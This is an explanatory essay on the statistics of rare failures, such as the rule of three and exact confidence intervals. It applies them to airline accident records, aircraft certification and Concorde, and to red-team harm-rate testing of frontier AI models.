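# Measuring rare failures in airline flight and in frontier AI

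## How failure counts become failure rates

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operation, such as accidents per flight, crashes per mile, or harmful answers per query. Engineers and regulators use these rates to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. They are usually estimated by counting failures and dividing by the amount of operation. A modest sample is enough when failures are common, but when they are rare, the estimate depends heavily on how much the system has operated and how closely one stretch of operation resembles the next.

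Commercial aviation comes close to the ideal case. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. Most flights are alike in the ways that matter, because a trained crew takes off, cruises and lands in a type of aircraft that may stay in service for decades. Fatal accidents are rare, at about one in every 5.6 million flights over the past five years, but there are enough flights for these accidents to be counted.

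Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, receive far more queries than airlines fly flights. However, one query may ask for a recipe while the next sets a model to work for hours on a company's servers. Developers also replace their models quickly, and there have been few generations so far. The record is therefore very large if counted in queries but very small if counted in models.

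### Exposure, trials and rates

Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have happened, measured in flights, hours, miles, queries or models. A trial is one unit of exposure that either contains the failure or does not. The failure rate, written p, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The failure needs to be defined in advance because the definition changes the rate. For example, Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge who also flags borderline replies will find a higher harm rate in the same model.

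What counts as a trial is not always obvious. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published document on its model Claude 2. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, and outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

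### The binomial and Poisson models

Suppose there are n trials, and each fails with the same probability p, whatever happens in the others. The chance of exactly k failures is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the binomial model. The term pᵏ is the chance that k particular trials all fail, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that all the others succeed. The fraction in front is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail.

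When n is large and p is small, almost everything depends on their product, the expected number of failures λ = np. The binomial formula then comes very close to a simpler one, the Poisson model:

P(k) ≈ e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Two million trials at a failure rate of one in a million and 200 trials at a rate of one in a hundred both have an expected count of two failures. The chance of seeing no failures is about 13.5% in the first case and 13.4% in the second.

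The Poisson model also suits continuous exposure, such as hours or miles, where λ is the rate multiplied by the exposure. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to judging whether a drug caused a reported harm, recommends the binomial when the denominator is a number of patients and the Poisson when it is patient-years.

### When there are no failures to count

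A record with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. It does make high rates implausible, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one failure. The chance of a clean record over n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

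p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues did the same for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Even with no such events, the upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

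The table below applies the rule to four sample sizes. The third is the number of airline flights in 2025. Some of those flights had fatal accidents, so that row shows what the rule would give if none had.

| Trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound, per million trials | The same bound as a fraction | Chance of a clean record if the true rate were one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | about 1 in 330 | 99.99% |
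| 1 million | 3 | about 1 in 330,000 | 90% |
| 38.7 million | 0.078 | about 1 in 13 million | 2% |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | about 1 in 330 million | effectively zero |

The bound is a fairly loose worst case. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) interpret it to mean that after n patients without the event, it would be quite possible to see three events among another n. In Kaur's figures for AI testing, no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set called AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A model that failed once in every 1,000 prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time.

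Bayesians also object that the rule ignores everything known before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks an example about the contrast agents that radiologists inject before a scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old risk. But suppose a doctor expected beforehand that the new agent would be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, that doctor's 95% upper bound would be 0.11%.

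Most of the difference comes from the doctor's prior belief, so the accuracy of the smaller figure depends heavily on that belief. Winkler and colleagues also show that priors meant to be neutral give very different estimates when the count is zero. An informed prior is fairly easy to defend for a drug that closely resembles an old one, but harder to defend for a newly trained AI model, because its developers may not know how closely it will behave like the last one.

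They also warn against using the bound as a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule's upper bound as the rate of false alarms gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their own best estimate of that rate gives 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious upper bound understated the danger.

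### When there are some failures

With one or more failures, the same reasoning gives a lower limit as well as an upper one. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, gives an example in which four of 20 items from a production line are defective. The best single estimate of the defect rate is 20%. The upper limit is 40.1%, the rate at which the chance of seeing four or fewer defects is 5%. The lower limit is 7.1%, the rate at which the chance of seeing four or more is 5%. Together the two limits form a 90% interval. Allowing 2.5% on each side instead gives a 95% interval, from 5.7% to 43.7%.

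Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, after Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). If many people each drew a sample and computed a 95% interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the four Claude 2 prompts out of 328, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper end is more than nine times the lower.

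When n trials produce no failures, the lower limit on the failure rate is zero, and the upper limit depends on how the 5% error allowance is divided. The rule of three assigns all of it to the upper limit, which gives about 3/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) assigns half of the allowance to the upper limit, which at 95% confidence would give about 3.7/n. The bounds in the table follow the rule of three.

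Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many more trials than setting an upper limit on it. Three million trials without a failure are enough to put a rate below one in a million. Estimating a rate of about one in a million to within 40% either way takes some 34 million trials by the exact method, according to McGrath and Burke (2021) in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. A sample of that size would contain about 34 failures, and the estimate's precision depends on that number. Comparing two systems also takes many more trials than setting a limit for one. By Kaur's calculation, 299 prompts without a harmful response can put a model's harm rate below 1%, but an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models.

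### Four conditions

All of these bounds rest on four conditions, and a larger sample does not by itself satisfy any of them.

The trials must be independent. If a tester puts one question to a chatbot in 1,000 slightly different wordings, and the chatbot has learned to refuse that question, the result is closer to one trial without a failure than to 1,000. Kaur notes that public test sets have this weakness because their makers generate many prompts from a few templates.

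A past failure rate is a guide to future failures only if the rate is stable. A lift's record of 100,000 trips without a fault offers little assurance about its first trip after an engineer installs new control software. A much smaller change, such as a different setting, can alter a language model's failure rate, so a measured rate applies to the model together with its settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses from one model to one fixed prompt and varied only the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. They saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

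The sample must resemble future use. A delivery robot that never fell during a summer of trials on dry pavements could still fall every day on ice. Kaur argues formally that, without some assumption linking test prompts to real use, a clean test result places no upper limit on the harm rate in real use, because the harmful cases may be very common in real use but almost absent from the test. Kaur also compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, however, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

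Finally, a failure count includes only the failures that someone notices. A smoke alarm maker that learns of faults only from customers' letters won't hear about faulty alarms in homes that have never had a fire. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thorough the search was whenever a study reports zero events, as well as how many patients it covered and for how long. If checks catch each failure independently with probability d, the rule of three becomes 3/(dn), so a check that catches one failure in ten makes the upper bound ten times as high. The drug-safety guide suggests multiplying the observed cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting, but this doesn't help when no cases have been observed.

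### Failures that the trials could not have produced

Suppose a company tests a chatbot in a million conversations where it can only write text, and the chatbot never deletes a customer's files. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three deletions per million conversations, but this bound is worthless because the chatbot could not delete anything during the test.

This reasoning works only if the trials could have produced the failure. A record without failures is informative because a high failure rate would probably have produced at least one. At a rate of 3/n, the chance of no failures is only 5%. But a chatbot without access to files cannot delete them, so the chance of no deletions is 100%, however often it will delete files once it has access. The same million conversations might set a very tight bound on the rate of insults, but that bound would not apply to deletions. Likewise,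 a failure that requires many copies of a model to work together cannot appear in tests of a single copy.

Testers can still learn something about kinds of failure they have not yet seen, as long as their trials could produce them. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) set an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. They build on the Good–Turing estimator, a 1953 method that also applies to undiscovered animal species. It estimates the chance of a new kind from the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once in 10,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is roughly 12 in 10,000.

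An ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if a developer recalculates it after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. The method of Li and colleagues keeps its guarantee under repeated checking. On a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, it also gave tighter bounds than two simpler methods based on Good–Turing. It bounds the probability of a new kind of failure, which could be anything from a formatting error to a wiped database. It requires testers either to draw tasks at random from those the system will be given in deployment, or to know how the two sets of tasks differ and reweight the results to match. Reweighting cannot make up for missing results on tasks that testers never ran.

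## The world airline fleet in 2025

For airlines, the natural trial is a single flight. IATA counted 51 accidents in the 38.7 million flights of 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight of the accidents were fatal, or 0.21 per million flights, and they killed 394 people on board and 35 others on the ground or in other aircraft (IATA, *2025 Full Year Accident Update*, 2026).

Flights are a better measure of exposure than hours or miles, because most of the danger comes near the start and end of a flight. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), cruising takes up 57% of a typical 90-minute flight but accounts for only 10% of the past decade's fatal accidents, while landing takes up 1% of the flight and accounts for 35% of the fatal accidents.

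### What counts as an accident

IATA counts accidents on commercial passenger and cargo flights by jets and turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) with a maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kg. It excludes executive jets, piston-engined aircraft, and military, test and maintenance flights. An event is an accident if it kills someone or does major structural damage that either costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's book value to repair, whichever is lower, or puts the aircraft permanently out of service. IATA also appears to exclude deliberate acts. Fortune's *2015 was one of the safest years ever for flying* (2016) reported that IATA's total for 2015 omitted two crashes widely blamed on pilot suicide and terrorism.

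Other organisations use different criteria. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also counts serious injuries, but its figures cover only scheduled flights. Boeing covers only larger jets and omits those built in China or the former Soviet Union because it lacks data on them.

| Source | Flights in 2025 (millions) | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights (95% interval) |
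|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 38.7 | 51 | 8 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.41) |
| ICAO | 38 | 85 | 4 | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.27) |
| Boeing | 33.1 | 36 | 3 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.26) |

IATA's fatal accident rate is more than twice Boeing's. Boeing leaves out the year's deadliest crash, Air India Flight 171, because its cause was still officially undetermined. Including it would raise Boeing's count of onboard deaths from 67 to 308.

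Definitions also change. IATA at first reported 30 accidents for 2023, a rate of 0.80 per million flights. It has since widened its definition and updated its data, and now reports 42 accidents for that year, a rate of 1.16. Comparing the original 2023 figure with the 2025 figure would show a large rise in accidents, much of it due to the revision.

### How much one year can establish

The table gives exact Poisson intervals. IATA counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 2025, which gives an interval of 0.98 to 1.73 per million. The upper end of this interval is less than twice the lower end, while for fatal accidents it is more than four times the lower end.

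These figures need an interval if they are used to estimate the underlying risk, which is what matters to a passenger deciding whether to fly next year. The same risk could easily have produced five fatal accidents or 12. The number of accidents that happened needs no interval, because IATA counted the whole year's accidents.

The fall in the accident rate from 2024 to 2025 could easily be due to chance. IATA described the 2025 rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights as better than the 2024 rate of 1.42, which came from 54 accidents in 37.9 million flights. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, 2025 would have had about 53 of the 105 accidents, given its slightly heavier traffic, and it had 51. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three-quarters of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 38% to a rise of 38%. An 80% chance of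 detecting a real fall from 1.42 to 1.32 would require roughly 2 billion flights at each rate, which is about 50 years of traffic at the 2025 level for each.

ICAO reported a much bigger improvement. It counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, and called the 60% fall in the rate a significant achievement. With counts this small, though, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in six. IATA's count of fatal accidents rose from seven to eight over the same period.

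### The improvement over ten years

As its main evidence of progress, IATA compares two five-year periods. There was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025.

These rates are based on fairly small counts. IATA's average for 2012–2016 was 10.8 fatal accidents a year, according to Breaking Travel News' *IATA reports further improvements in airline safety for 2017*. That makes 54 accidents in about 189 million flights. For 2021–2025, the published rate and traffic imply 31 accidents in 172.5 million flights. If the risk had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The rate fell by an estimated 37%, with a 95% interval from almost no fall to a fall of about 60%.

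The result also depends on which accidents count. IATA's published annual figures for 2021–2025 add up to 28 fatal accidents rather than 31. The count of 31 may be higher because the definition now includes accidents that killed only people outside the aircraft. With 28, the chance of such a large difference between the periods falls to about 2%. Either way, this comparison is moderate evidence that flying became safer and weak evidence of how much safer.

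The improvement is much clearer against an earlier baseline. IATA (2017) reported an average of 13.4 fatal accidents a year for 2011–2015, and IATA (2016) an average of 17.6 for 2010–2014, or 88 in all. If traffic had been equal in 2010–2014 and the later period, chance would produce a gap as wide as 88 to 31 less than once in a million comparisons. Boeing's figures for jets are also strong evidence of a large improvement over 20 years. The fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 is 60% below that of the previous decade, based on 31 fatal accidents compared with roughly 63. The chance of a fall that large without a real change is below one in 10,000, and adding the Air India crash hardly alters it.

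### Non-fatal accidents and near misses

Counting all accidents also makes the ten-year comparison more precise. IATA's rate for all accidents fell from 1.97 per million flights in 2012–2016 (about 370 accidents) to 1.27 in 2021–2025 (about 220). This 36% fall is almost the same as the fall for fatal accidents, but its 95% interval is much narrower, from 24% to 45%. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a fall this large less than once in a million comparisons.

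The true improvement may be larger. IATA has not adjusted its $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005, so less serious damage now counts as an accident. But most of the fall came early in the period. The five-year average was already 1.26 in 2021 and has changed little since.

Using all accidents as evidence about fatal ones assumes that the share of accidents that are fatal stays about the same. That share was roughly 14% in both of IATA's periods, but it has changed a great deal in Boeing's longer records, where 32% of jet accidents from 1959 to 2015 were fatal, compared with 10% from 2016 to 2025. The share also depends on the mix of accidents. The most common kind in 2025 was the tail strike, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway. None of the nine tail strikes was fatal, so training that halved their number would lower the total accident rate by about 9% but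 might not prevent any deaths.

Airlines and regulators also count precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident but did not. Near misses between aircraft are an example, and so are landings made too fast. The fatal accident rate from one type of precursor is

rate of fatal accidents = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor ends in a fatal accident

Suppose that one landing in 1,000 is dangerously fast, and that one in 10,000 of these ends in a fatal crash. The fatal crash rate is then one in 10 million flights. A year of world traffic would include almost 39,000 fast landings, enough to measure their rate very precisely, but only about four crashes from which to estimate the chance that a fast landing ends in one. Multiplying the two estimates cancels out the number of fast landings and leaves crashes divided by flights, so counting fast landings adds no precision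 to the estimate of the fatal crash rate.

Precursors help if the chance of a crash after each one is known from another source, such as a longer record. They also help to track changes over time if that chance is stable, and they can warn of a danger before anyone dies. In IATA's incident database, reports of jammed satellite navigation signals rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of faked signals rose by 193%. These increases are far too large to be chance variation in the counts, but part of them could come from crews reporting more often. The reports also don't measure how often a faked signal leads to a crash.

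### Regions and causes

Splitting the accidents by region leaves fewer in each, so the intervals widen quickly. The rates below are from IATA. CIS is the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries.

| Flights covered | Accidents in 2025 | Accidents per million flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 51 | 1.32 | 0.98 to 1.73 |
| North American airlines | 16 | 1.68 | 0.96 to 2.73 |
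| European airlines | 11 | 1.30 | 0.65 to 2.33 |
| African airlines | 7 | 7.86 | 3.2 to 16.2 |
| North Asian airlines | 1 | 0.16 | 0.004 to 0.89 |
| CIS airlines, turboprops only | 4 | 64.86 | 18 to 166 |

African airlines' accident rate is clearly above the world rate, even though it is based on only seven accidents. The rate fell from 12.13 per million flights in 2024, but accidents fell only from 11 to seven, which could easily be chance. The turboprop rate in the CIS rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 in 2025. These aircraft made only about 62,000 flights in 2025, so each accident added about 16 to the rate.

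A region without deaths is also hard to judge. Airlines from the Middle East and North Africa have had no deaths on board since 2019. They made about 1.9 million flights in 2025. By the rule of three, that many flights without a fatal accident only puts the fatal accident rate below 1.6 per million flights, a limit almost eight times the world rate.

The rates of accidents from particular causes are also hard to measure. In 2025 there was one "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. It killed 48 people. The 95% interval for the rate of such accidents runs from 0.0007 to 0.14 per million flights, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. IATA also reported no accidents from loss of control in flight, which is usually a leading cause of death. But it put half of the year's fatal accidents, including the Air India crash, into a category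 used mainly when there is too little information to classify them. ICAO, by contrast, attributed nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control.

### Counting deaths

The number of deaths varies much more from year to year than the number of accidents, because one crash can kill hundreds of people. ICAO (2016) counted between 90 and 125 accidents a year from 2011 to 2015, and between 173 and 904 deaths. Of the 394 people who died on board airliners in 2025, 241 died in the Air India crash and 64 in the mid-air collision near Washington.

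People on the same aircraft usually live or die together, so their deaths are far from independent. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total deaths by the sum of the squares of each accident's deaths. For 2025 this gives about 2.4, so the 394 deaths provide roughly as much information as two or three equally deadly accidents. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate for all accidents, 35% for fatal accidents and 65% for deaths.

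Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, nevertheless prefers a measure based on deaths. In *World Airline Safety* (2019), he asks how likely it is that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass died on the flight, which is the risk a passenger faces. A count of fatal accidents treats a crash that kills one of 200 people the same as one that kills them all.

By this measure, the risk has roughly halved every decade. According to MIT News' *Study*, a report on Barnett's work with Jan Reig Torra, there was one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. These figures include deliberate attacks, so a change in what counts as an accident cannot explain the trend.

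The number of deaths per passenger is very unstable over short periods. In 2017, only seven of the 4 billion passengers on scheduled flights died in accidents, about one in 570 million. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, warned against jumping to conclusions from that year. ICAO's figure for 2025 is 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about one in 13 million.

Even five years can be too short to measure the risk of dying on a flight reliably. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by safety record, and the top two together had a death risk of about one in 80 million in 2018–2022. Of the 153 passengers who died in those countries, 123 were on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the risk would have been about one in 400 million. A second crash like it would have raised the risk to about one in 44 million. The third tier's risk was 36.5 times the first's, though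 sorting countries by safety record can exaggerate such a gap if the same accidents are used both to sort the countries and to compare them.

### How comparable flights are

Airline flights meet the four conditions for estimating a failure rate unusually well, though not perfectly.

Accidents on different flights seem to be largely independent. From 2016 to 2025 the annual accident rate ranged from 1.06 to 1.61 per million flights, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Independent accidents at a constant rate would give about 0.19, so the year-to-year changes look like chance. But this comparison could easily miss a rare shared cause, such as the design fault behind the two 737 MAX crashes.

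The accident rate is fairly stable over a few years but not over decades, so a longer record contains more accidents but includes years when flying was more dangerous. Wear can also raise the risk for a single aircraft, making its early flights a poor guide to its later ones. In November 2025 an engine separated from the wing of a 34-year-old UPS cargo jet as it took off from Louisville, and investigators traced the failure to cracks from fatigue and overstress in the parts that held the engine on.

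Past flights closely resemble future ones for the fleet as a whole, but accident rates vary widely within it. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had a rate of 0.98, compared with 2.55 for the rest. That gap is too large to be chance, but it does not show that audits prevent accidents. Airlines outside the audit programme fly mostly turboprops, so some of the gap comes from their aircraft.

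Fatal airliner crashes are very hard to miss. The total for non-fatal accidents is less certain, because whether a damaged aircraft counts as an accident can depend on an estimate of the repair bill. Information about the causes of accidents is even less complete. According to IATA, investigators had finished only 63% of their inquiries into the 203 accidents of 2019–2023, and only 19% in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate.

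## New aircraft types: the one-in-a-billion requirement, Concorde and the 737 MAX

The world fleet's accident rate is based on tens of millions of flights a year, many by aircraft types with long records. A newly designed airliner has no record. Before it may carry passengers, regulators require the manufacturer to show that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new aircraft long enough to check that figure, so engineers calculate it. Concorde and the Boeing 737 MAX were both certified and later crashed in ways that engineers had judged very unlikely or had not foreseen.

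### Where the figure comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ranks failure conditions by the harm they could do. A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning engineers do not expect it to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which could kill a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which make the crew's work much harder. The guidance explains how to comply with a rule that the agency revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

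The one-in-a-billion requirement dates from Concorde's certification. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, which is one per billion flight hours.

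The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. Suppose a type's whole fleet flies 60 million hours before it is retired. One condition at the limit would cause 0.06 crashes on average, but 100 such conditions would cause six. If flights last about two hours, the fatal accident rate that IATA reported for 2025 is roughly one per 10 million hours from all causes, which is about the rate the British regulators had allowed for systems alone.

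The FAA warns that its numbers are not goals for accident rates and that meeting them is not enough. With a few narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare engineers calculate it to be. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Why test flying cannot verify it

By the rule of three, it takes three billion flight hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in a billion hours. At the 2025 rate of 38.7 million flights a year, and assuming two hours per flight, the world's airliners would take almost 39 years to fly that many hours. A test programme of 5,000 hours without a failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,700 hours, a limit 600,000 times higher than the target.

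Butler and Finelli (1993), two engineers at NASA, worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit per hour. At a constant failure rate, the average time between failures is

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

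or about 1.14 million years. Testing ten units side by side would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 units would shorten it to 114 years. Even then, the testers would have only one failure from which to estimate the rate.

A Bayesian calculation is just as discouraging. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. They represent this ignorance by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible beforehand. A system with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt₀) of getting through the test, so after the test each rate gets a weight proportional to that chance. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours, e^(−λt), over these weights gives

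P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a 1% chance of another 100,000. Estimating the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion requires about a billion hours already flown without a failure.

The formula depends on which prior is used to represent ignorance of the failure rate, a problem that Winkler and colleagues raised about drug trials with no adverse events. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates and raises the chance of another 1,000 clean hours from 50% to 71%. But even with this prior, it would take about half a billion clean hours to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in the next hour. Much less testing would be enough only if there were already good reason to believe that the failure rate is very low.

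### Why fixing faults does not close the gap

Testers fix each fault they find, which should make the next version more reliable. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure rates of successive versions and uses it to predict the latest version's rate. This could greatly reduce the testing needed if the failure rate fell fast enough.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. In the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours, so to meet the 10⁻⁹ target it can fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of inputs. The trend reaches that level after 23 fixes.

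But testers have to find a fault before they can fix it, and the last faults almost never appear. The 23rd fault would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, it would take an average of 340,000 years to find. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered a much slower system, with one input a minute, that testers could run at 1,000 times its normal speed. Finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years.

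These figures assume that the trend continues. They are extrapolated from six observed failure rates, the lowest near one in 1,300, to rates more than 100 billion times lower. A single fault that does not fit the pattern would invalidate the prediction, and no feasible test would reveal that fault.

### How engineers reach one in a billion

Engineers get around the problem by breaking a very rare event into more common ones that they can measure. The FAA gives an example with two faults that are catastrophic only in combination. The first occurs about once in 10 million hours, so its chance of happening on a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second occurs four times per million hours but stays hidden until mechanics inspect the part, which they do every 1,000 hours. Its chance of being present can therefore reach 4 × 10⁻³. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both is

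(2.5 × 10⁻⁷) × (4 × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁹

Nobody could measure 10⁻⁹ directly, but the second fault would occur about 12 times a year in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The example design still breaks another FAA rule, which limits the chance of a hidden fault of this kind to one in 1,000. Inspecting the part every 250 hours would meet that limit.

Engineers draw a fault tree for a whole system. They start from the catastrophe and work backwards through every combination of faults that could cause it, then add up the probabilities. They also work forwards from each part, asking what would happen if it failed.

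Much of the data comes from older aircraft. If a pump has flown for 50 million hours on one type, its record also applies to a new type that uses it in much the same way. This is one reason manufacturers often change proven designs in small steps. The FAA accepts service experience with a similar system as evidence, and may need little other evidence for a simple system.

Software does not fit this method well, because it does not wear out. A fault is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the software receives the inputs that trigger it, so there is no catalogue of failure rates. For complex software, regulators rely on "development assurance", a prescribed routine of specifying, reviewing and testing the code. This makes mistakes less likely but does not measure how many remain.

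### When failures are not independent

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a control program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. Each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system fails if at least two are wrong on the same run. If the versions fail independently, this happens about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as 1%, a million times greater.

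Independence looks plausible for hardware faults in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but less so for programmers' mistakes, because programmers may all misread the same ambiguous specification or mishandle the same difficult case. To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

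That experiment worked because the programs were fairly unreliable. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure. Testing can expose a large dependence between versions, but it cannot rule out a smaller one that is still dangerous.

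The FAA asks manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure by analysis. They examine each zone of the aircraft for systems close enough to damage one another, and search for errors in design or maintenance that could disable several systems at once. They also consider outside events that could defeat several protections together. The FAA's examples include fire, leaking fluids and burst tyres.

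### Doubt about the calculation itself

A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is only as good as the analysis behind it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that the doubt belongs in the estimate. Suppose that an assessor is at least 99% sure that a new aircraft's chance of crashing on a flight is no more than 10⁻⁹, and believes that it is at most 10⁻³ if the analysis is wrong. The upper limit on the chance of a crash on the next flight is then

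0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This limit is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake, so halving that chance would halve the limit, while lowering the claim to 10⁻¹² would make no noticeable difference.

The figures of 99% and 10⁻³ are illustrations. Bishop and colleagues say regulators should study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Flights without accidents also reduce the limit, but slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor is initially 80% confident that the chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per mission. After about 1,000 missions without an accident, the upper limit falls to one in 10,000.

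### Concorde

Concorde entered airline service in 1976 and had no fatal accident for 24 years. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Phillips (2000) wrote in the Washington Post that the crash had turned Concorde, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous.

Both rankings came from a very small record. LA Weekly and AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* both put Concorde's whole career at about 80,000 take-offs. The world fleet in 2025 made that many flights in about 18 hours. By the rule of three, 80,000 flights without a fatal accident put the rate below 37.5 per million flights, or one in about 27,000. An aircraft 100 times as dangerous as the 2025 world fleet would have had about a 19% chance of producing the same clean record.

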